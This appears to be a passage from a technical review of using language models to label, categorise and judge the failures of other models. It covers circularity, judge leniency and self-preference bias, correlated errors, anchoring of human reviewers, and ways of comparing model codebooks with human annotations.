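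The second codebook covers politicians' statements about European summits. Its fallback label, "Descriptive", is for statements that give nobody credit or blame, and it accounts for 60.5% of the full collection. Llama used it too often. In the first sample, 29 of the 70 statements it labeled "Descriptive" belonged elsewhere. Tai and Li traced this to a rule that treated statements with "must" or "should" as descriptive, even if they credited someone. After they narrowed the rule, F1 on new statements rose from 0.589 to 0.653 for the shared-credit label and fell from 0.623 to 0.605 for "Descriptive".

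The revisions worked better with some models than with others. With Gemma 4 31B, the new rules for the violence codebook also improved "Other", but the summit rule didn't produce the same gains. Another rule, designed for Gemma, improved its results on shared credit but made Llama's worse. A team should therefore test a fallback rule with the model that will apply it.

Both codebooks had fixed categories and human labels to compare against. Open coding starts with neither, so the approach is most relevant to the later step of sorting labels into categories. The very small share of failures under "Other" in ErrorAtlas could mean that the list covers the failures well, or that failures that fit no category well were placed in broad ones such as "Missing Required Element". Reading a random sample of failures from the broadest categories would help to show which explanation is right.

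### Labels that are too narrow

Pushing for specific labels can produce so many that the counts aren't useful. On the collection of 2,000 science-fiction stories, a tool called LLooM produced 269 topics, or about one for every seven stories. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) found that human coders also often made their codes needlessly complex. Models came closer to the reference codes on short sentences but lacked the depth needed for complex material.

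Some measures reward excessive detail. Purity is the share of documents whose human topic is the most common one in their group, so giving every document its own group would earn a perfect score. In the tests by Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, Mistral-7B divided the bills into 317 topics, although even the detailed human list had only 112. Its purity was the highest of the six methods, at 0.75, but its adjusted Rand index was the lowest, at 0.09, because it separated many bills that belonged together.

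*A Computational Method for Measuring Open Codes in Qualitative Analysis* proposes another way to detect excess codes. The method merges the codebooks of several coders, human or model, and measures how much of the combined set each coder covers and how far each differs from the others. A coder with many codes that nobody else uses may have found something new or may have split the material too finely, so someone still has to read those codes.

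Considering the possible fixes is a practical way to decide how far to split a failure label. Splitting "memory issue" is useful if a full KV cache and a full graphics card need different changes. Splitting the cache errors further by model is useful only if the models need different settings. Otherwise, a single count of all seven cache errors is more useful.

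## When models label and check the failures of models

A label can be specific and consistent across runs but still name the wrong cause. Suppose a programming agent misunderstands a Python function and writes a faulty line of code. A second model with the same misunderstanding overlooks that line and blames another, and a third model approves the explanation. This problem, called circularity, arises when the models that produce, merge or check the labels share the errors that the analyst is looking for. Repeating the analysis is unlikely to reveal it, because the models will probably make the same mistake again.

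### Where circularity enters

In many pipelines, a single model writes the diagnoses, the labels and the categories, so nothing checks the errors it starts with. The failures may also come from a related model with similar training and gaps in knowledge. A judge model may approve a wrong label because it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it. Researchers may also design a new method around the categories and then test it on the cases those categories came from.

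Three of the pipelines from earlier sections divide the work as follows:

| | Study of code-reasoning evaluators | ErrorMap | AutoTraceGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the failures | Three evaluators, two of them running on GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 | 83 models | Agents on six sets of tasks |
| Labels | GPT-5.2 | gpt-oss-120b | One of four OpenAI models |
| Categories | GPT-5.2 and an OpenAI embedding model | gpt-oss-120b | The same model |
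| Judge model | None | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | GPT-5 |
| Information from outside the pipeline | Experts' verdicts on the reasoning | Benchmark scores and reference answers | Task outcomes and a human list of failures |

In their study of evaluators, Li and colleagues describe a category of fault they call "self-generated reference bias". SocREval, one of the systems they examined, counts an error as agreement because its own answer contains the same error. They call this circular validation and recommend that evaluators rely on outside evidence or independent sources instead.

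Their own analysis only partly follows that advice. The experts' verdicts came from outside, but GPT-5.2 did every coding step, including labeling why the evaluators had misjudged the reasoning. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had written the reasoning in two of the four datasets.

A model that is given the correct verdict can still mislabel the cause of a failure if it shares the misunderstanding behind it. If GPT-5.2 had also treated `logging.shutdown()` as safe to use in a reset, it would still have had the experts' verdict that the reasoning was wrong. But because the prompt required a cause, it would probably have attributed the failure to another step. The failure would then have been counted under the wrong cause.

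### A new evaluator tested on the old failures

Li and colleagues used their categories to design a new evaluator, VERA, which runs on GPT-4o mini and works in two stages. In the first, the model reads the task, the reasoning and the final output, and can search the web to check technical claims. It gives the reasoning a whole-number score r from 1 to 10, which the program converts to a base score p between 0 and 1:

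p = (r − 1) / 9

In the second stage, the model estimates how ambiguous the task is (a) and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity (h), both on a scale from 0 to 1. If a is at least 0.4, the program applies a penalty for poor handling:

score = max(p + a × min(2h − 1, 0), 0)

One task was to write a function that sets options in the programming language R, but it didn't specify which options. The reasoning covered three options without mentioning that the task left the choice open. VERA's first stage gave the reasoning 6 out of 10, so p was 0.556. The second stage scored a at 0.5 and h at 0.2, which makes the penalty 0.30 and the final score 0.256. Li and colleagues report 0.466, which doesn't follow from their formula. Both scores are below the midpoint, which is consistent with the experts' judgment that the reasoning was incorrect.

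Li and colleagues tested VERA on the same 732 pieces of reasoning that the failures came from. They measured success with Somers' D, which is calculated over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning. It is the share of pairs in which the correct piece scores higher, minus the share in which the incorrect piece scores higher. A perfect evaluator gets 1, and random scores give about 0.

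| Dataset | Best of six other evaluators | VERA | VERA without the evidence check | VERA without the ambiguity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval (writing functions) | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| SWE-bench (fixing reported issues) | 0.16 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| ClassEval (summarising code) | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| DebugBench (finding bugs) | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

VERA did best on all four datasets, but the comparison favours it. Li and colleagues knew how three of the other evaluators had failed on these cases and designed VERA to avoid those failures, and they chose the 0.4 threshold by trying different values on the same data. The threshold made little difference, since VERA's average Somers' D was 0.379 with it and 0.371 when the penalty applied to every task. The design as a whole could still suit these datasets better than others, and a test on new cases would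 show whether it does.

The results without the evidence check weaken the charge of circularity. When Li and colleagues removed the check, VERA's score fell on every dataset, and on SWE-bench it fell to about chance. The experts' verdicts determine these scores, so GPT-5.2's labels for the failures don't affect them. If GPT-5.2 had wrongly labeled lack of evidence as a cause, supplying evidence would probably not have helped this much.

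The reply is partial because it supports the proposed cause but doesn't show how common it was. Evidence could help VERA whether missing evidence explained a fifth of the original failures or three-fifths. The two reduced versions also don't test the category for self-written references, since neither version writes one. The drop on SWE-bench has another possible explanation. The benchmark's issues and their fixes are public, so a web search could have found the fix itself as well as general documentation.

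### Why approval by a judge model is weak evidence

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked ErrorMap with a judge model from a different company, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge received the analyst model's full input and its finished analysis, and rated whether the analysis correctly explained the error. It rated 89% of the analyses correct for ErrorAtlas, 90% in a comparison of two Gemini models and 94% on MMLU-Pro, for an average of 91.1%.

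This test is easy to pass because the judge only has to check an explanation it is given, and a failure often has several plausible ones. In the Tasmar case, for example, a judge could confirm that the answer left out the inactive ingredients without considering whether the user had wanted them.

The acceptance rate also combines the quality of the labels with the leniency of the judge. Let A be the acceptance rate, w the share of labels that are wrong, s the share of right labels that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong labels that it accepts:

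A = (1 − w) × s + w × f

Suppose that a third of the labels were wrong and the judge accepted every right one. The right labels would account for 66.7 percentage points of the 91.1, and the other 24.4 would have to come from wrong labels. The judge would then have accepted about 73% of the wrong ones (24.4 / 33.3). Other combinations fit the same result:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Share of wrong labels accepted |
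|---|---|
| 9% | 1% |
| 15% | 41% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 33% | 73% |
| 50% | 82% |

The 91.1% figure can't show which row is closest to the truth. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues could narrow down the candidates by giving the judge some deliberately wrong analyses and counting how many it accepts.

An experiment with the same judge suggests that it can be lenient. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct mark free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without a reference answer. It marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but that model got only 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions. If 41% of the free-text answers were also right, the judge must have accepted at least half of the wrong ones (30 of every 59). For answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct,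 the same calculation gives at least a third. ErrorMap's judge had an easier task because it was given the reference answer when there was one, so these figures are only a rough guide to its leniency.

In ErrorMap's other check, the judge preferred the assigned category to a random one 92% of the time. This check can also pass wrong categories, because the assigned category only has to fit better than the random one. For instance, if a case that belongs in "Incomplete Reasoning" is assigned to "Logical Reasoning Error", the judge will still prefer the assigned category to most random ones.

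The judge rejected 8% of the assigned categories. Suppose it never rejected a correct one. If it chose at random whenever the assigned category was wrong, it would accept half of the wrong categories, so 16% of all assigned categories would be wrong. If it accepted 80% of the wrong categories because they were close to the right ones, 40% would be wrong. Comparing each assigned category with the most similar alternative would be a harder and more informative test.

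### How often models share errors

The risk of circularity depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if they picked at random. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

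Even independent models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that, when they are wrong, such models pick the three wrong options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Two of them would then agree in 46% of cases (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), compared with 33% if they chose at random. Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured may therefore come from the questions rather than from a connection between the models.

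On the larger leaderboard, with other factors equal, models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different companies. If a team takes its analyst model and its judge from two leading companies, the two models' errors may therefore be less independent than the team expects.

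Kim and colleagues also tested using one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for the other models. The judge marked a wrong answer right if it had given the same answer. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A judge of failure labels that made similar errors would reject some good diagnoses as well as accept bad ones.

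Goel and colleagues asked whether judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. They measured similarity with a version of kappa that uses the models' answer probabilities and corrects for the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Across nine judges and 39 other models, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Part of this preference was justified, because the more similar models were often more accurate too. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and was 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

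### Newer models as judges of their own work

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer judges show related problems. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models answer yes-or-no questions about outputs, which resembles deciding whether a label is right. One set of questions came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The judge had to say whether a program would pass a given test, and the true result was known from the benchmark. Pombal and colleagues then looked only at failed tests and calculated this ratio:

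ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge without self-preference has a ratio of 1. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, about 6 for gpt-oss-120b (ErrorMap's analyst model) and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some Gemma and Qwen models showed no clear preference. GPT-5 was still right about 97% of all tests, but it was far more likely to make mistakes on its own failed code. This is probably because a model that misread the task when writing a program misreads it again when checking the program. Favouritism towards a familiar style seems a less natural explanation because the questions have such definite answers.

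The effect was much weaker on IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two of them. Judges can check for commas by reading the text, but predicting how a program behaves requires the same understanding as writing it. Diagnosing a failure is usually more like predicting a program's behavior. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference on IFEval but did not remove it.

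Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst. The main measure compares how different judges rank the same answer:

bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote the answer)

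A lower rank is better, so a positive result means the judge favoured its own answer. All eight judges did so, by 1.22 places on average. For example, if the other judges ranked an answer at 4.5 on average, the judge that wrote it would typically rank it at about 3.3.

A judge may prefer answers from its own family because they really are better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also raises. This method deals with it by having every judge rank the same answer, so the answer's quality can't explain why the rankings differ. But it compares each judge with other models rather than with physicians, so it doesn't establish whose ranking was right.

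The judges in the main test did not know which model had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing model names from failure logs is therefore unlikely to prevent self-preference.

All of this research is about models that judge answers. None of it measures how often a model misdiagnoses the failures of a closely related model, which is the figure an error analyst would need. It gives reasons to expect that such misdiagnoses happen and that a second model will miss some of them.

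### Is checking easier than diagnosing?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "somewhat circular". They defend it by arguing that verifying an answer is generally easier than producing one, although they add that this may not always hold. If it does, a model acting as the judge can catch mistakes that it might have made as the analyst.

The defence is convincing for some kinds of error. Finding three cubes that add up to 2,001 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 1 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,001. Similarly, a judge can easily confirm that Gemini's final answer left out two of the three solutions.

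An ErrorMap diagnosis is correct only if the named error exists, was the first major one, and caused the failure. To verify that, the judge has to check that no earlier step contained a major error and that correcting this one would have led to the right answer. That can take as much work as the original diagnosis. If the judge confirms only that the named error exists, it will accept a diagnosis that picked the wrong one of two real errors.

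### Comparing codebooks from different models

Lu and colleagues addressed another concern about AutoTraceGT, that a model might write the categories it expects to find regardless of what the logs contain. They used GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b to build codebooks for three sets of logs, covering customer service, web browsing and programming. For each set of logs, they then measured how far the different models' codebooks covered each other's categories.

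Lu and colleagues used three baselines to estimate how much codebooks would overlap without shared logs. The first compared codebooks for different sets of logs, written by any of the models. The second compared codebooks that the same model wrote for different sets of logs. For the third, they shuffled the dataset names among the codebooks 1,000 times and recalculated the overlap. Codebooks that different models wrote for the same logs overlapped more than in any of these baselines, for all three sets of logs (p < 0.001).

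The same-model baseline, which compares GPT-5 mini's codebooks for web browsing and programming, is the most useful of the three. If GPT-5 mini mainly reused the same categories whatever the logs contained, these two codebooks would overlap at least as much as the web-browsing codebooks by GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Lu and colleagues found that they overlapped less, so the contents of the logs clearly affect the categories. The agreement between models therefore can't come only from generic categories that would fit any logs.

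The test can't rule out a misreading that the models share. Suppose a website loads slowly and all four models mistake the agent's repeated clicks for carelessness. "Clicks without thinking" would then appear in all four web-browsing codebooks but in none of the programming ones. The overlap on web browsing would rise above the baselines, and the shared mistake would count as evidence of a real pattern.

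This is more of a concern because all four models come from OpenAI. Lu and colleagues tried one outside model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on the programming logs only. Its runs met the stopping rule after a median of four rounds, which shows that the pipeline works with another company's model. But they don't report how far its categories overlapped with those of the OpenAI models. They acknowledge that one model on one dataset can't establish that the results hold across model families, and that leading models may share biases.

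Lu and colleagues also used GPT-5 as the judge when they compared GPT-5 mini's codebooks with a human list of failures, although two people later checked a sample of its decisions. The result therefore depends partly on whether two models from the same family interpret a category the same way.

### Testing categories against outcomes

Lu and colleagues tested whether their categories could predict task failure, an outcome that doesn't depend on how a model reads the log. Unlike VERA's test, theirs didn't reuse cases, because they divided the logs into training and test sets and built the codebook from the training logs alone. A model then marked which categories appeared in the first half of each log, and a separate program learned to predict from these marks whether the run would fail.

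They scored the predictions by how often a failed run received a higher predicted risk than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results with GPT-5 mini, alongside two simpler methods:

| Logs | Codebook categories | Asking the model directly, with examples | Clusters of similar logs, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Web browsing | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
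| Customer service | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The categories predicted failure better than the model did when asked directly, so they capture something real about the runs. But unlabelled clusters predicted failure equally well on programming and better on customer service, so good predictions don't require a correct explanation. In the invented example of the slow website, "clicks without thinking" might predict failure well because slow pages would cause both the clicks and the failures. A developer who trusted the label would try to make the agent more careful, when it only needed to wait for the page to load.

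## How the labels are compared with human judgement

A judge model can make the same mistakes it is supposed to catch, so researchers also have people check the labels. In an acceptance review, a person sees the model's label and says whether it is valid. In blind coding, a person names the cause of the failure without seeing the model's label, and researchers then compare the two answers. Only blind coding measures how often people would name the same cause themselves, because a reviewer can find a label defensible without being the one who would have chosen it.

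### An acceptance review of 65 cases

In their study of code-reasoning evaluators, Li and colleagues used an acceptance review to check GPT-5.2's diagnoses and labels. They drew 65 of the 1,069 failure cases at random and found valid diagnoses and labels in 61 (93.8%). They don't say in the main text who reviewed the cases or what made a diagnosis valid.

They chose the sample size for 90% confidence and a margin of error of 10 percentage points. The usual formula is:

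n₀ = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here z is 1.645 for 90% confidence, e is the margin of 0.10, and p is the expected share of valid cases. Researchers who can't predict p set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. The result is 67.7 cases. Because there were only 1,069 cases in total (N), a correction makes the sample slightly smaller:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

This gives 63.7, which rounds up to 64. Rounding z to 1.65 gives just over 64, which rounds up to 65, and this is probably how Li and colleagues got their number.

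The review leaves a fairly wide range for the true share of valid cases. The Wilson interval is a good way to estimate that range when a share is close to 100%:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In a sample of 65 cases, 93.8% were judged to have a valid diagnosis and label. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 85% to 98%, so between roughly 25 and 160 of the 1,069 cases could have an invalid diagnosis or label.

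A sample of 65 gives very little information about rare categories. If a category covers 2% of the cases, the sample has about a 27% chance of containing none of them (0.98⁶⁵) and will contain only 1.3 on average. Even a category that covers 10% of the cases would have only six or seven in the sample. If there were six and the reviewers accepted them all, the true share of valid cases in that category could still be as low as 61%. The four invalid cases that Li and colleagues found could all belong to one small category, which would make that category's count unreliable even though the overall share of valid cases is high.

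The review covered the diagnoses and labels but not the later merging. For example, a reviewer could accept `no_documentation_lookup` for the logging case, and GPT-5.2 could still put that label in the wrong category.

### Blind coding of 297 cases

Chirkova and colleagues used blind coding to test models that explain why generated text failed. Members of the team read 297 failed outputs from 12 datasets and described each problem in their own words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether the tested model's explanation matched the person's. GPT-4o's explanation matched for 197 of the 297 outputs (66.3%).

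Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, did about as well at 68.7%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 65.0%. The margin of error for each is about 5 points, so the test doesn't show which of the three is best. All three did clearly better than much smaller models such as Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which matched the annotators in 30.7% of cases.

The average also hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Cases | Matched by GPT-4o |
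|---|---|---|
| Pizza orders (semantic parsing) | 34 | 94.1% |
| School mathematics | 17 | 88.2% |
| Translation from English to Russian | 38 | 65.8% |
| Following instructions | 34 | 55.9% |
| Questions from a writing forum | 13 | 30.7% |
| Questions from a lifestyle forum | 21 | 19.0% |

A developer whose system resembles the lifestyle forum can expect a match rate far below the overall 66.3%. That figure also depends on how many cases the team took from each dataset.

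The judge model also makes errors. To measure them, a person decided whether the two explanations were equivalent in 50 cases from four of the datasets. Claude and two other leading commercial models agreed with the person 85% to 90% of the time. If Claude was wrong in 15% of all 297 cases, the true share of matches could be anywhere from 51%, if its errors were all false matches, to 81%, if they were all missed matches. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle.

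A mismatch doesn't always mean that the model was wrong. In the case where the system hit its output length limit, GPT-4o reported that the answer was incomplete. The judge recorded a mismatch, but Chirkova and colleagues consider both explanations correct, since the limit made the answer incomplete.

### Why the two rates can't be compared

The figures of 93.8% for GPT-5.2 and 66.3% for GPT-4o aren't evidence that GPT-5.2 labels failures much better, although it may. The two studies looked at different kinds of failure, and people decided which labels were valid in the GPT-5.2 study, while a model decided which explanations matched in the GPT-4o study.

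Acceptance review and blind coding would give different rates even for the same labels and failures, because many failures have more than one defensible cause. Suppose a model names a defensible cause in 94 of 100 cases, and 47 of those 94 have a second cause that is just as good. A reviewer who sees the labels accepts all 94. A blind coder names the same cause as the model in the 47 cases that have only one. In the other 47, the coder picks one of the two causes at random and matches the model about half the time, which brings the total to about 70 matches.

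The more useful rate depends on how the team will use the labels. A defensible label may be enough for a developer who only needs a real problem to fix in each case. But if the team wants to report how common each cause is, the choice between two defensible causes affects the counts. An acceptance review can't reveal that a model always chooses the same one.

### How seeing a label changes the answer

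An acceptance rate can also be high because the model's label has influenced the reviewer. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible, which is called anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly anchoring affects people who label text. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, most of whom worked on 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The codebook had 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

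Some workers labelled the quotes without help. Others saw GPT-4's labels presented as plain text suggestions, as suggestions marked as AI-generated, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also gave | 40% | 81% to 87% |
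| GPT-4's F1 score, with the workers' labels as the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions, while the F1 score and the count of quotes come from the plain text version. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its score rose because the reference labels had become more like its own. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose for the same reason, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers saw its suggestions. A team that corrects a model's labels by hand and then scores the model against the result can therefore expect the score to be too high.

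Anchoring also changed the counts. "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination when people worked alone, but tied for second most common when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. If these motives had been causes of failure, the suggestions could have changed the order in which a developer fixed them.

When reviewers all see the same suggestion, they tend to accept it together, so high agreement between them doesn't rule out its influence. All five workers gave 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Marking the suggestions as coming from AI didn't prevent the effect. With suggestions, the workers became more confident that they understood the task but did no better on the test questions. They didn't work faster either, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions.

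The experiment doesn't establish how much anchoring affects error analysis. The workers were not experts, and Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose a subjective task. A programmer who knows the code may readily reject a wrong diagnosis. But finding a different cause in a log with hundreds of steps takes far more effort than choosing a different label for a short quote, which could make reviewers more willing to accept the diagnosis they are shown.

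Some of the added labels may also have been right. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what a text reveals about its writer, annotators missed some clear cases that a language model found. One was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which they should have labelled as written by a vegetarian. The researchers showed the model's labels only after the annotators had made their own judgement, and an expert then reviewed a set of cases chosen for disagreement. This order gives a team an independent comparison and still lets it use the model to catch omissions. The model's labels may anchor the expert, but by then the annotators' first answers have already been recorded.

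### Comparing whole codebooks

Checking single cases can't show whether a model's list of categories is missing an important kind of failure. Lu and colleagues tested for such gaps by comparing AutoTraceGT's codebooks with lists that human experts had written for three sets of agent tasks: ALFWorld's household tasks, the online shop WebShop, and GAIA's questions that require web research. The logs also came with an expert's explanation of each failure.

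GPT-5 mini built the codebooks, and GPT-5 judged which categories matched. Recall is the share of human categories that the codebook covers, and precision is the share of codebook categories that match a human category. The last column gives the share of logs where at least one category covers the expert's explanation. Lu and colleagues ran the same comparison for the codebooks from a single prompt.

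| Tasks | Method | Human categories | Model categories | Recall | Precision | Explanations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | AutoTraceGT | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| ALFWorld | Single prompt | 15 | 10 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.8% |
| GAIA | AutoTraceGT | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| GAIA | Single prompt | 11 | 12 | 54.5% | 41.7% | 46.0% |
| WebShop | AutoTraceGT | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |
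| WebShop | Single prompt | 10 | 10 | 63.6% | 70.0% | 78.8% |

On every set of tasks, AutoTraceGT covered more of the human categories than the single prompt did, between 73% and 91%. The human lists are short, so the difference is only two or three categories each time. AutoTraceGT's codebooks were also longer, which gave them more chances to match a human category, and on ALFWorld a smaller share of its categories had a human counterpart.

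Some of these percentages are impossible given the category counts beside them. No whole number of categories is 75% of 15. The figure would fit 15 out of 20, which would mean dividing by the length of the model's list. For GAIA, 73.7% and 63.2% are 14 and 12 out of 19, but neither list has 19 categories. Both recall figures for WebShop would fit a human list of 11 instead of 10. The later review covered 7, 8 and 2 unmatched categories, which doesn't fit the reported precision either, because it would make the precision 65%, 53% and 85%. Lu and colleagues may have averaged several runs or counted some categories in parts. The figures are good enough to show that AutoTraceGT found most of the human categories, but small differences between them mean little.

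An expert's explanation counts as covered if any category in the codebook fits it, even if AutoTraceGT would have put that log in a different category. The 82.4% for ALFWorld therefore measures how often the codebook has a suitable category, not how often the pipeline assigns the right one. This makes the test easier than the one Chirkova and colleagues used, although it resembles blind coding in that the experts wrote their explanations independently of the codebook.

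### Checking the judge and the unmatched categories

All these figures depend on GPT-5's decisions about matches, so Lu and colleagues checked its decisions with blind coding. GPT-5 was prompted to consider whether a fix for one failure would also fix the other, and to reject a match if either description was so broad that it covered several unrelated mechanisms.

Two graduate students each reviewed 100 pairs of one human category and one AutoTraceGT category. GPT-5 had called half of the pairs matches. The students saw only the two definitions in each pair and judged whether the categories matched. They agreed with each other on 87 pairs (kappa 0.74). Kappa with GPT-5 was 0.66 for one student and 0.76 for the other, so GPT-5 agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other.

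The students agreed with each other on 87 pairs. Of these, they accepted seven that GPT-5 had rejected and rejected one that it had accepted. GPT-5 was therefore stricter than the students, so the coverage figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Because the students didn't read any logs, this check can't show whether the failures happened, only whether GPT-5 can match descriptions.

The same students then reviewed the 17 AutoTraceGT categories that had no human counterpart. This time they saw excerpts from the logs and the memos in which the model had explained its labels. Both students judged all 17 to be real patterns of behaviour. They agreed that 14 were related to failure, while the other three often accompany failure but are not failures themselves.

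One new ALFWorld category covered agents that take no valid action when one is required. The human list had categories for invalid and impossible actions, but both apply only when the agent tried something. A GAIA category covered agents that announce a new plan and then carry on as before. Such examples show why a category missing from the human list shouldn't automatically count as an error. But this second check was an acceptance review, and the memos gave arguments for each label, so anchoring may have contributed to the perfect result.

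### Measures that treat no coder as correct

If human lists can be incomplete, it makes sense to look for measures that don't use one person's labels as the answer key. *A Computational Method for Measuring Open Codes in Qualitative Analysis* proposes four, which score each coder against the merged list of everyone's labels. A language model helps with the merging by writing definitions. The four measures are:

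- **Coverage:** how much of the merged list the coder found, with more weight on labels that several coders found.
- **Overlap:** how much the coder's labels agree with those of the others, once the coder's own influence on the list has been removed.
- **Novelty:** how much the coder found that nobody else did.
- **Divergence:** how far the coder's labels are distributed differently from those of the rest of the group.

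As a simplified example, suppose three coders produce a merged list of five causes. All three found the first cause, two found the second, and only one coder found each of the other three. The weights are 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 8. A coder who found the first three causes has a coverage of 6 out of 8, or 75%. The full method also reduces the influence of coders who write very long lists.

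The research team tested the measures on 127 chat messages from users and designers of Physics Lab, an educational app. Four human coders and four versions of a model with different prompts labelled the messages. The team then replaced one of the model coders with deliberately bad ones. A coder that had labelled an unrelated, invented conversation had a coverage of only 35.6%, and its divergence rose from 64.9% to 75.7%. The measures therefore detected labels unrelated to the data. A coder told to write far too many labels had high coverage (78.7%) and high novelty (68.1%), but its divergence hardly changed.

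Repeated runs gave similar values, and three of the four language models tested in the merging step gave almost the same results. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, merged more labels and raised coverage and overlap by about 4% to 6%. A more serious limitation is that coders are judged against the group, so if most of them are models that share a mistake, a person who reads the log correctly will look like an outlier.

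In *Processes Matter*, Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2025) used the Physics Lab messages to compare what people and models contribute. Four people wrote 340 labels, and five methods based on GPT-4o or topic modelling produced 652. The three methods that worked on groups of messages produced 23 to 60 labels each, many of them broad themes. The two that processed messages one at a time produced 240 and 282 labels, which were closer to the people's.

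Two researchers took 81 labels from the merged list and, without seeing the merging program's decisions, recorded which coders had found each one. Fifty-seven of the labels came from only one side or one method, but 25 of those added little, usually because another coder had expressed a similar idea in different words. Another 20 added something substantial, of which people had found 8 and models 12.

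The models' best labels were mostly based on the content of a single message, while the people's were mostly based on how messages relate to each other. For instance, one person noticed that a user had changed the subject without responding to the previous message. Chen and colleagues reran the analysis with six models and different settings, and none of the models produced that label or a similar one. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The result still matters for agent logs, where a failure often involves the relation between steps, such as when an agent ignores a warning from step 4 in step 30. A score based on the number of matching labels would not show that one kind of label is missing.

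### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Researchers may also want a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test for this that needs only a modest number of human labels. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the missing one did. The model passes if this is true for enough of the annotators. Of six models tested on ten datasets, some could replace people on some tasks.

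This test requires the same people to label every case, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and picks a fixed number of human labels for each. It measures how well these labels agree, then replaces one label per case with the model's and measures again. The model passes if agreement does not fall meaningfully. About 100 cases were often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

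Both tests are better suited to applying a finished codebook than to open coding, where someone would first have to match differently worded labels. Passing also shows only that the model reproduces what the human annotators have in common, so a model that makes the same mistakes they all make will do well.

### When people disagree too

A match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would match. Chirkova and colleagues have only one human explanation for each of their 297 cases. GPT-4o's 66.3% would be close to human performance if a second person would have matched the first in 70% of cases, but far below it if the second person would have matched in 95%.

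Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, measured both kinds of agreement and then asked an expert who was right. Three trained people and five language models labelled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant, using a codebook with 72 labels. A message could have several labels, so the team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that two coders share by the number that either of them used:

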